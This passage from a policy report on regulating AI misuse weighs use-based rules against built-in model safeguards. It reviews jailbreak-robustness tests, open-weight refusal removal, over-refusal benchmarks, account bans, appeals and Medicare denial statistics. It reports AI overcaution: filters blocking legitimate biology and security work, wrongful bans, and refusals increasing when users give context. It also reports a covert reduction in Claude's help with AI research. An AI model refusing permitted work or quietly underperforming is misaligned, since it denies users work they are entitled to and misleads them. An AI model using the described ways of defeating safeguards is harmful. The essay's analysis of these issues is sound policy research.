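Technical rules can also encourage people to work around them. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. Similarly, a threshold for computing power may exempt a model that spreads misinformation because it took little computing power to train, while covering a harmless one that predicts the climate.

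They would still allow technical rules as a last resort, on three conditions. Rules about use must be impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule must outweigh its costs. They think catastrophic risks such as biological weapons could justify such rules. A requirement that image generators have filters against fake intimate pictures of real people might also qualify.

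Wang and colleagues also want regulators to consider everything a person would need to cause harm. Someone who gets instructions for a pathogen from a model still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, so controls on those may stop an attack even if the model's refusals fail. These controls may become less effective if AI finds ways to use uncontrolled materials.

For decisions about benefits, jobs and loans, the recommendation to target how models are used favours appeal and redress. It puts the main duties on the organisation that makes the decision and can reverse it. It also allows for prevention, since a rule about use can require an agency to test a summarising tool before relying on it. Wang and colleagues support building limits into the model for the few harms that meet their three conditions.

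A rule about uses of AI can still fail to protect the disability claimant if, like Colorado's new law, it exempts tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer. It would be better for the rule to cover any use of AI in deciding whether to stop someone's benefits, even if the model only summarises the file.

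## How well refusals withstand deliberate misuse

Wang and colleagues would reserve built-in limits for a few severe harms, but people who intend such harms are unlikely to give up at the first refusal. They can reword the request, send it again or switch to another company's model. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so anyone who has one can reuse it.

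### Layers of safeguards

Developers combine several safeguards, so that if a request gets past one, the next may still stop it. The student who wants to shut down a hospital's computers might face five of them.

Before training, the developer can remove material about cyberattacks from the data, so the model never learns some of what the student wants to know. But a model that is good at writing software can work out a lot about how to break it, and anyone who can train the model further can teach it the missing material. Removing the material also makes the model less helpful to the hospital's security staff.

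In refusal training, the developer uses many examples of harmful requests to train the model to decline them. This stops a student who makes such a request directly. Its weakness is that the model sees only the conversation, so it can't check who is asking or why.

Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that scan requests before the main model answers them or scan answers before the user sees them. They can catch answers the main model should have refused to give, and the developer can improve them without retraining the main model. But a filter covers only the subjects its makers had in mind, so a company might have an excellent filter for biological weapons and a poor one for cyberattacks.

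A company that monitors an account's history may notice a pattern that no single question reveals, and it can then ban the user. By then the user may already have some useful answers, and can try to open another account.

Restricting access is the strictest safeguard. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a conference report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, mentions that Anthropic chose in early 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public. OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Nobody outside the approved group can use such a model, but the restriction doesn't stop an approved user with bad intentions or a thief who copies the model.

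### What the UK's testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than thirty advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October 2025. To test safeguards, the institute's specialists pose as attackers, often working with the developers, and record how much expert time they need to find a universal jailbreak.

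Researchers found an attack that got past the safeguards in every system they tested. Once an attack succeeded, the system's answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The effort required varied widely, however. One model took 10 minutes to break because an attack that was already public worked on it. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and the testers had to develop a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. It attributes the progress to additional layers of safeguards and to companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. The comparison is good evidence of what a determined developer can achieve, but because it covers only two models, which AISI doesn't name, it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

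Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI often found the safeguards on other subjects much easier to break, even in the same model, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. This is partly because some kinds of misuse resemble legitimate work more than others. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but security staff routinely ask about software flaws, so a strict filter on those questions blocks many legitimate users.

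Resistance also varied widely between companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Open-weight models were about as quick to break as the worst-defended closed ones.

AISI found only a very weak correlation between models' capability and their robustness to attack. It compared their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. How much work the developer puts into a model's defences seems to matter most. This strengthens the case for regulation, because a rule can make a company do more of that work, whereas nobody could do much about robustness if it came with capability.

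The testers recorded whether a model complied with harmful requests. This doesn't measure danger because, as AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes, compliance doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. But models can give non-experts real help. In another AISI study, non-experts tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a workable one were 4.7 times higher for those using advanced models than for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

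### Newer results

The models in the institute's December 2025 findings are now more than a year old. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four newer models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

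FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 across every subject tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000.

This result is consistent with the British finding that every system can be broken. FAR.AI used automated software to combine known techniques, and its prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. An expert who learns from each failure would probably do better. But the result means that cheap attacks no longer work on every leading model, a real change from the model that was broken in ten minutes.

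FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, a set of attacks that any advanced model should withstand, based entirely on defences that some developers already use. Regulators could use this list. Under the EU's nudification ban, for example, safeguards are judged against the state of the art, and a company whose model falls to a $58 attack can hardly argue that no better defences exist. Developers might prepare for the listed attacks and neglect others, though FAR.AI has kept some of its attacks secret.

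The newest large test is a public contest that ended on 27 November 2026. The security company Gray Swan invited people to break 26 models, and 4,508 participants sent the models 5.7 million messages. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of attempts succeeded. The success rate was lowest against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and highest against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%.

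Even a 0.3% chance of success per attempt adds up, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of breaking the hardest model after about 230 attempts, and the easiest after six. If the company banned each account after 20 attempts, the attacker would succeed before the ban about 6% of the time against the hardest model and 91% of the time against the easiest. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures, and a banned attacker may come back under another name. But monitoring is clearly much more useful when the model's refusals are already strong.

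Only 1,179 of the 4,508 people who chose to enter a jailbreaking contest, about a quarter, achieved any jailbreak. Casual misusers would presumably succeed less often, at least until someone shares a working attack.

Gray Swan also runs its own tests on new models. The chance that a single attempt would get help with biological weapons was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. For chemical weapons it was 1.4% and 5.7%.

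None of these figures account for the harm refusals do to legitimate users, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests, though for now it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

Independent evidence of this kind depends on access to the models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute as testing leading systems before and after release. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the institute won't get to test new models from either company. Outsiders can still attack the models the companies sell to the public, but they would find weaknesses only after release.

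### Why open weights defeat a duty to refuse

Suppose a law required every general-purpose model to refuse to help with cyberattacks. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a regulator can test it at any time and order the company to fix any failures. With an open-weight model, the regulator can test only the version the developer published. A student who wants to attack a hospital's computers can download that version, remove the refusals and run the result on a private computer.

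Removing refusals from an open-weight model is cheap and needs only basic techniques, according to AISI. The other safeguards are no harder to avoid, because a user can run the model without the filters and has no account for the developer to monitor or ban. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies people already have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) concludes that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

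A developer could therefore obey the law on the day of release and still do little to stop the student. The EU's nudification ban has a similar problem. It covers forbidden images that users can get without "significant technical modification" of the system. If removing refusals counts as significant, a developer can comply by building in refusals that anyone can remove. If it doesn't count because it is so easy, publishing the weights of almost any capable image model might break the law. The regulation doesn't settle this, so a court may eventually have to.

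Some open-weight models hardly refuse even before anyone has altered them. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. A publicly available attack on the previous version still worked on V4-Pro.

British and American government testers got a similar result with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected hospital would be a harder target. The best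 American models got much further on average, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure what they could do.

Open weights also have large benefits. An organisation can run such a model privately, adapt it to its own work and be sure it won't change without warning. Hugging Face's investigators relied on GLM-5.2, which AISI judged to have the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at the time. A ban on releasing such models would have left them without it.

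Legislators who want to limit the misuse of open-weight models therefore have to regulate something other than refusal. They could restrict what a model can do when it is released, or ban the release of weights for models above some level of danger. China, where several leading open-weight models come from, proposed rules in October 2026 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the draft would also restrict tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

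### Removing the knowledge from the model

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still leave dangerous material out of the training data. Unlike an external filter, this safeguard remains part of the model when other people run it. In 2025, AISI saw early evidence that leaving out such material could prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but thought it unclear how well this would work in practice.

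Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 23 October 2026. The company had removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the exercises it used to train the model further, but kept general coding. It said it did not want to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts, on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

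| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Without the cuts, the model scored 57 points higher than K3, which was released 14 weeks earlier. At that pace, 9.5 points is a little over two weeks of progress. Test scores don't rise so steadily, so this is only a rough estimate of how small the delay may be.

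The likely reason is that Moonshot kept the coding skills. Finding flaws in code takes much of the same understanding as writing it, so a developer can't remove all of a model's ability to find flaws without damaging its ability to write code. The method may work better for biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and a model can do most of its ordinary work without it.

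An attacker could also choose DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the one Moonshot released, so the cuts did little to reduce the hacking ability already available to the public. They did keep Moonshot from adding to it, which is all the company said it was trying to do. If every developer of open-weight models followed the same policy, the most dangerous freely available model would improve more slowly, but a single company that didn't follow it could undo this.

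### Anthropic's pause on releases

A company that keeps its weights private can hold a model back until its filters are ready. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently done this. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that it had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". Anthropic had found that these filters fell short of what it thought more capable models required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause.

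Some news coverage confused the release pause with Anthropic's separate decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the training delay was meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The release pause has no announced end date and depends on the filters.

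Only four months earlier, Anthropic's Fable 5 had been one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break. A safeguard that is adequate for one model may not be enough for a more capable successor, because jailbreaking the successor would let an attacker do more. Any level of robustness required by law would therefore need to rise as models improve.

The pause was also voluntary. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. The evidence supports him, but his point weakens the case for relying on voluntary choices, because a competitor with worse filters is free to release its model anyway, and the student can use that one.

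### Failure, or a delay worth having

Someone could reasonably conclude from this evidence that refusals have failed. The British testers broke every system they tried. If one company turns an attacker away, the attacker can go to another, and FAR.AI accepts that security depends heavily on the weakest models that attackers can use. On this view, a legal duty to refuse burdens honest users and barely slows down the people it targets.

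AISI draws a different conclusion from the same tests. It doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because building a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so somebody will eventually build one without good safeguards. But strong defences on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know about or expect a dangerous ability and when malicious people can use it. During that time, companies can repair vulnerable software and governments can prepare.

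It is better to judge safeguards by degree, because that is how people judge most other security measures. A bank locks its safe even though a skilled burglar could drill through it. The developers' trade group, the Frontier Model Forum, has also begun to treat robustness as a matter of degree. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the Forum's proposal to grade jailbreaks by how much they let an attacker do, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Security teams already rank software flaws in a similar way to decide which to fix first.

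But open-weight models are catching up with closed ones faster, which makes the delay less useful as a buffer. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI measured only cyber abilities, so the gap for biology could be longer or shorter.

Even that figure assumes that the closed models' safeguards keep working. Suppose a company releases a well-protected model in January that can break into hospital networks, and an open-weight model with the same ability follows in June. Hospitals have five months to prepare. If another company releases an equally capable closed model in February that anyone can jailbreak for $58, they have one month. The length of the buffer depends on the least protected model with the dangerous ability, however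 good other companies' safeguards are. This is a strong argument for a common legal minimum for safeguards that applies to all developers of the most capable models, and the FAR.AI results suggest that such a minimum is technically achievable.

How much the delay helps also depends on the harm. Five months is enough to repair a lot of software, especially if defenders can use the best models to find the flaws first. It helps less against a new pathogen, since developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. But safeguards are strongest against biological misuse, and they probably hinder legitimate users least there. A biological attacker also has to do difficult physical work, so making the instructions hard to get may stop some people altogether.

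Refusals can no longer do much to keep determined people from making fake nude images and cloned voices, because tools that make them are already widely available. The flood of pictures from Grok suggests that refusals in the leading commercial products can still prevent a good deal of casual abuse, but they won't stop a fraudster who has downloaded a voice model. A bank that holds a suspicious payment for a day would better protect a father who hears his daughter's cloned voice on the phone.

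## What refusals cost legitimate users, and whether they can appeal

A legal minimum for safeguards would also affect people who intend no harm. In October 2026 a security researcher who posts as log4j published a description of how they reverse engineered their own Samsung television, examining its software to work out how it functions. Two days later OpenAI closed the researcher's account, which held about $500 in credit, for "cyber abuse". It restored the account after eleven days and apologised, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

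A ban like this is a decision about a person, even though the person didn't apply for anything. OpenAI in effect predicted from the researcher's activity that the researcher was an attacker, much as a lender predicts that an applicant won't repay. The prediction was wrong, and the researcher knew a fact that counted against it, which was who owned the television. A refusal is a smaller decision of the same sort, because a developer that trains a model to decline a kind of request decides in advance about everyone who will make one.

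### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal often happens because a harmless request superficially resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running Python program. A model trained strictly against violent requests may refuse because of the word "kill".

Researchers measure over-refusal by writing harmless prompts that look harmful and counting how many a model declines. The well-known XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts, and the later OR-Bench has 80,000 in ten categories, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts each, including 5,914 harmless ones from over-refusal tests. It found that the older tests were "close to saturated",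 meaning that good models now find them so easy that the results barely differ between models.

Developers report similar results. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 very rarely refused legitimate requests on topics covered by the company's usage policy, and later ranked Opus 5 among the best recent models on this measure. Avoiding such refusals is harder in security work. In coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

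These figures describe the model itself, but a separate filter may flag a user's request first. When a filter flagged a request to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered it instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' general index, mostly science questions. Another testing company, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A model can therefore score very well on over-refusal tests while the product built around it is of little use to a biologist.

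Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August 2026. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic expected the biggest difference on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could also expect about 60% fewer interruptions in security work. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Competition therefore partly substitutes for an appeal, at least for customers who can easily leave.

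Models that take spoken requests refuse harmless ones much more often. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which uses harmless questions that sound harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. The rates shifted noticeably with the general instructions the testers gave the models beforehand, so a company that builds a product on a model can increase or reduce over-refusal.

*RefusalBench* (2026) puts 141 prompts about biological research to 19 models, five times each, in its main test. It adds 15 control prompts, because a low refusal rate proves little if the model would answer anything. The control prompts have no defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose, and a well-designed model should refuse at least 95% of them. The scoring looks for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of a reply. This crude method could miss a model that agrees politely and then leaves out everything useful.

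Explaining a request to a model can make a refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused people who defend computer systems more often when they said they had authorisation. Mentioning permission may mark the request as sensitive, or the models may have learned that attackers make the same claim. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found the same pattern in criminal law, using small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Some suspicion is justified, because anyone can type "I'm a security researcher", but honest users can end up worse off for explaining themselves.

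### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

Even an accurate filter will mostly block legitimate requests if misuse is rare. In an invented example, a model receives one million requests, of which 100 are misuse. A filter that catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else would block 95 misuses and about 5,000 legitimate requests, so about 98% of the requests it blocks would be legitimate.

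The table varies the numbers, keeping the share of misuse that the filter catches at 95%.

| Misuse per million requests | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Misuses stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.075% | 95 | 750 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 34% |

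The second row shows the effect of cutting wrongful blocks by 85%, the reduction Anthropic reported for biology. Nearly nine in ten blocks would still stop someone with a good reason to ask. The last row might describe a filter that examines only requests about making pathogens more dangerous, where a much larger share of the people asking mean harm. Narrowing the subject a filter covers can therefore help more than improving the filter.

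Whether 98% is tolerable depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In the first row, the filter blocks about 53 legitimate requests for every misuse it stops. If each block wastes $5 of somebody's time, stopping one misuse costs about $263, which is worth paying to stop an attack on a hospital but not an insulting poem. If nine in ten misusers then get the same help from an open-weight model, preventing one misuse costs about $2,630. An average of $5 also understates the loss to people like Hugging Face's investigators, who ran into the safeguards during a break-in.

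A LessWrong post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends Anthropic's early filters on the grounds that if the company couldn't safely release Fable 5 without them, users would have had to use Opus for everything. Getting Opus 5% of the time, the post argues, is better than getting it all the time. This is a good reply to someone who received a slightly weaker answer. It is less convincing as a defense of how cautious the filters were, because Anthropic was able to remove most of the biology interruptions about two months after the launch. It also doesn't help users who have lost their accounts.

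### Proving who is asking

A company can check a user's identity outside the conversation, where a false claim is harder to make. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI describes one such programme and acknowledges that its safeguards may get in the way of developers and security staff while it adjusts them. In April 2026 OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave vetted members GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic's programme for security professionals takes the same approach.

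Verification works by making misuse rarer. Suppose checks cut misuse among members from 100 requests per million to five. The filter in the first row would then block 5,000 legitimate requests to stop fewer than five misuses, so the company could safely loosen it for that group.

But many people with honest reasons would never apply. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, describes people who used AI to revive smart-home devices that the manufacturer had abandoned, or to remove advertising from their televisions. They are hobbyists, and a programme for organisations that defend critical software is of little use to them. Koebler expects them to move to open-weight models, which fewer people can run.

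Membership of OpenAI's security programme does not guarantee continued access either. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026) relays an unverified complaint from a ChatGPT customer who was a member and protected the account with a physical key. The account stopped working on 7 November without warning. The customer suspected that connecting through several countries had set off an alarm, but OpenAI would not discuss the case on a public forum.

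### Appealing a ban

Anthropic and OpenAI both let users appeal a ban. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a user logs in with the banned account and fills out a form, and can still export their data. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* describes a similar form, but OpenAI says only that it "may" tell the user its reasons and "may" reassess the decision. Misusing the complaints process can also lead to action.

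OpenAI's list of measures it takes against users includes warnings, closed accounts and limits on sharing, but not a model's refusal to answer. Someone who gets a refusal can reword the question or try another company, but neither option gets a person to review the refusal. With millions of conversations a day, a hearing for each refusal would be impractical. A reasonable substitute would be a button for reporting wrongful refusals, with published figures on what the company did about the reports.

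Anthropic publishes numbers on bans in *Platform Security* (2025), a later report on the second half of 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from these numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
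| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while the share of banned users who appealed barely changed. That share was slightly higher in the first half of 2025, at about 5%, when Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) counted 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals. The success rate of appeals tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or become more willing to admit them.

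The figures can't show how many bans were wrong. If the only wrong bans were those overturned on appeal, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in six months. If bans that were never appealed were wrong at the same rate as those that were, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because many banned accounts must belong to spammers or to people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, and they have little reason to appeal. A reviewer could narrow the range by checking a random sample of a thousand bans.

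OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government data requests and child-safety reports, but not of bans or appeals. OpenAI's European reports cover complaints in separate data files, for EU users only. The other evidence is individual accounts, which are weak evidence. 凤凰网 reported a Reddit post in which a paying user said OpenAI rejected an appeal in about an hour, having linked the account to another that the user denied owning. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that people were losing appeals without explanation. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a fault had closed some accounts by mistake and asked those still locked out to contact them. If the complaint is accurate, the appeal process had missed errors that the company already knew about.

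### Complaint rights under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of online platforms a right to complain to the company about moderation decisions and then take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* confirms that its users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" in this way. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act, and the protections trained into the company's models also apply outside that scope.

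On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that most people use ChatGPT for conversation rather than search, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. The right to complain is part of the rules for platforms, so this designation doesn't extend it to users whose questions ChatGPT declines. The risk assessment might still help them if regulators ask OpenAI to count wrongful refusals.

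These rights already apply to social media, where platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025, by Maynard's calculation in *DSA appeals*. Most of those complaints concern posts and come from a few huge services, so the figure is weak evidence about AI bans. Closed accounts are harder to review. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent dispute bodies, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms fail to supply the content needed to check a suspension in the vast majority of cases. An outside reviewer of an AI ban would need the conversations that led to it, which the user might not want a stranger to read.

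### Who writes the rules

A handful of AI companies decide for everyone what their models will refuse. An appeal can show that a company misapplied its rule, but some users object to the rule itself. Koebler, for example, thinks AI companies are protecting other large companies from customers who want control of the devices they bought.

Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that people outside these companies should be able to challenge the rules together, and that the companies should have to respond. They call this public contestability. Existing appeals mostly handle one person's complaint about one result. Cohen and Suzor set three conditions for public contestability: groups must be able to organise, several bodies must share power and check each other, and the public must have information that doesn't come from the company.

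The television case shows what happens without the first of these. Eric Raymond, a famous open-source programmer, publicly attacked the AI companies' restrictions, and the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI was fixing them. log4j got the account back about a week later. Nobody can be sure that the publicity was the reason, but most users have neither a scandal nor a personal contact to help them, and Cohen and Suzor observe that outsiders often need one or the other to get a technology company's attention.

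Anthropic trains its models on a constitution, a public statement of the principles the models should follow. Anyone can criticise it, which is an advantage over a secret policy. But users can't learn from a published rule how a filter will apply it. According to Gogineni, OpenAI had no rule against reverse engineering with its coding tool, and people lost their accounts for it anyway.

Companies have also consulted the public. Anthropic asked 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, Meta has tried citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI has funded research on democratic procedures. Cohen and Suzor object that the company still chooses the participants and the questions, and decides what to do with the answers. A thousand Americans also can't represent users in Lagos or Jakarta. Consultation before a rule takes effect is worth having, but it gives people no power over the company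 if they later find that the rule harms them.

The best argument for keeping outsiders at a distance is that some safeguards need secrecy. If a company published exactly what sets off its filters, attackers could adjust their requests until they got through. But Anthropic hid more than the details of a filter when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to a passage in the system card, the document on the model's abilities and safety. According to the passage, Anthropic had made Claude less effective at helping to develop advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic gave a safety reason, that AI was speeding up its own development, but the rule also hindered its competitors. A user who doesn't know about a restriction can't appeal against it, and may rely on poor work.

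Anthropic backed down within days and promised to make the restriction visible. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company told *Wired*, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. A company can keep a filter's triggers secret and still tell users that it has blocked them and which policy it was enforcing. An independent auditor could see the withheld details in confidence and publish how often the filter is wrong. Cohen and Suzor would add that the auditor needs protection from arbitrary dismissal and shouldn't sell the company other services.

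## How often people appeal benefit and health-coverage decisions

Only about 3.5% of the account holders Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 appealed, but many of the others were probably spammers with no grounds for appeal. Public benefits and health insurance offer a better test of whether a right to appeal corrects errors. Most applicants need the money or treatment, their appeal rights are well established, and governments publish figures on how many people use them. Most of these decisions don't involve general-purpose models, but the figures indicate what people do when an organisation turns them down.

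### Denials of treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These members usually need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before they have expensive care such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay. Insurers must report to the government how many requests they deny, how many denials patients or their doctors appeal, and how the appeals end.

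KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, analyses these reports. According to its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. That is about 472,000 appeals and 381,000 full or partial reversals, with more than 3.6 million denials left unchallenged.

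We can't assume that insurers were also wrong in 80.7% of those cases, which would mean nearly three million more wrongful denials, because patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal and are more likely to appeal when the case is strong. Figures from traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, weakly support this explanation. In 2022, people there appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of the appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. The pattern is not consistent, though, since they appealed only 6.6% of denials for certain outpatient services and won just 22.2%.

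A reversal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal.

A random sample of denials is a better guide to how many were wrong. A 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department examined a random sample of 250 prior-authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers had made during one week in June 2019. It found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. The sample is small and old, and the government has since tightened the criteria that insurers may use. Still, 13% is so far below 80.7% that selection must explain much of the difference.

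The table shows how many wrong denials would have gone uncorrected in 2024 under different assumptions. The last column counts every reversal as a corrected mistake, which makes the appeal system look more effective than it is.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials left in place | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 363,000 | 51% |
| 13% | 472,000 | 45% |
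| 40% | 1.45 million | 21% |

Even on the most favourable assumptions, appeals corrected only about half of the mistakes. They were also a weak deterrent, because an insurer could expect an appeal against roughly one denial in nine. In Shavell's numerical example, liability added nothing to regulation even when half of the victims sued.

Appeals can still show which insurers have a problem. Centene denied 12.3% of requests, well above the average, and lost 95.5% of the appeals, while Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, lost 51%. An insurer with Centene's record is either denying requests carelessly or failing to get the documents it needs the first time. A regulator could investigate Centene without waiting for more of its members to appeal, but it would have trouble knowing which treatments to examine, because the government has not collected the figures by type of treatment.

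### Why the published rates don't match

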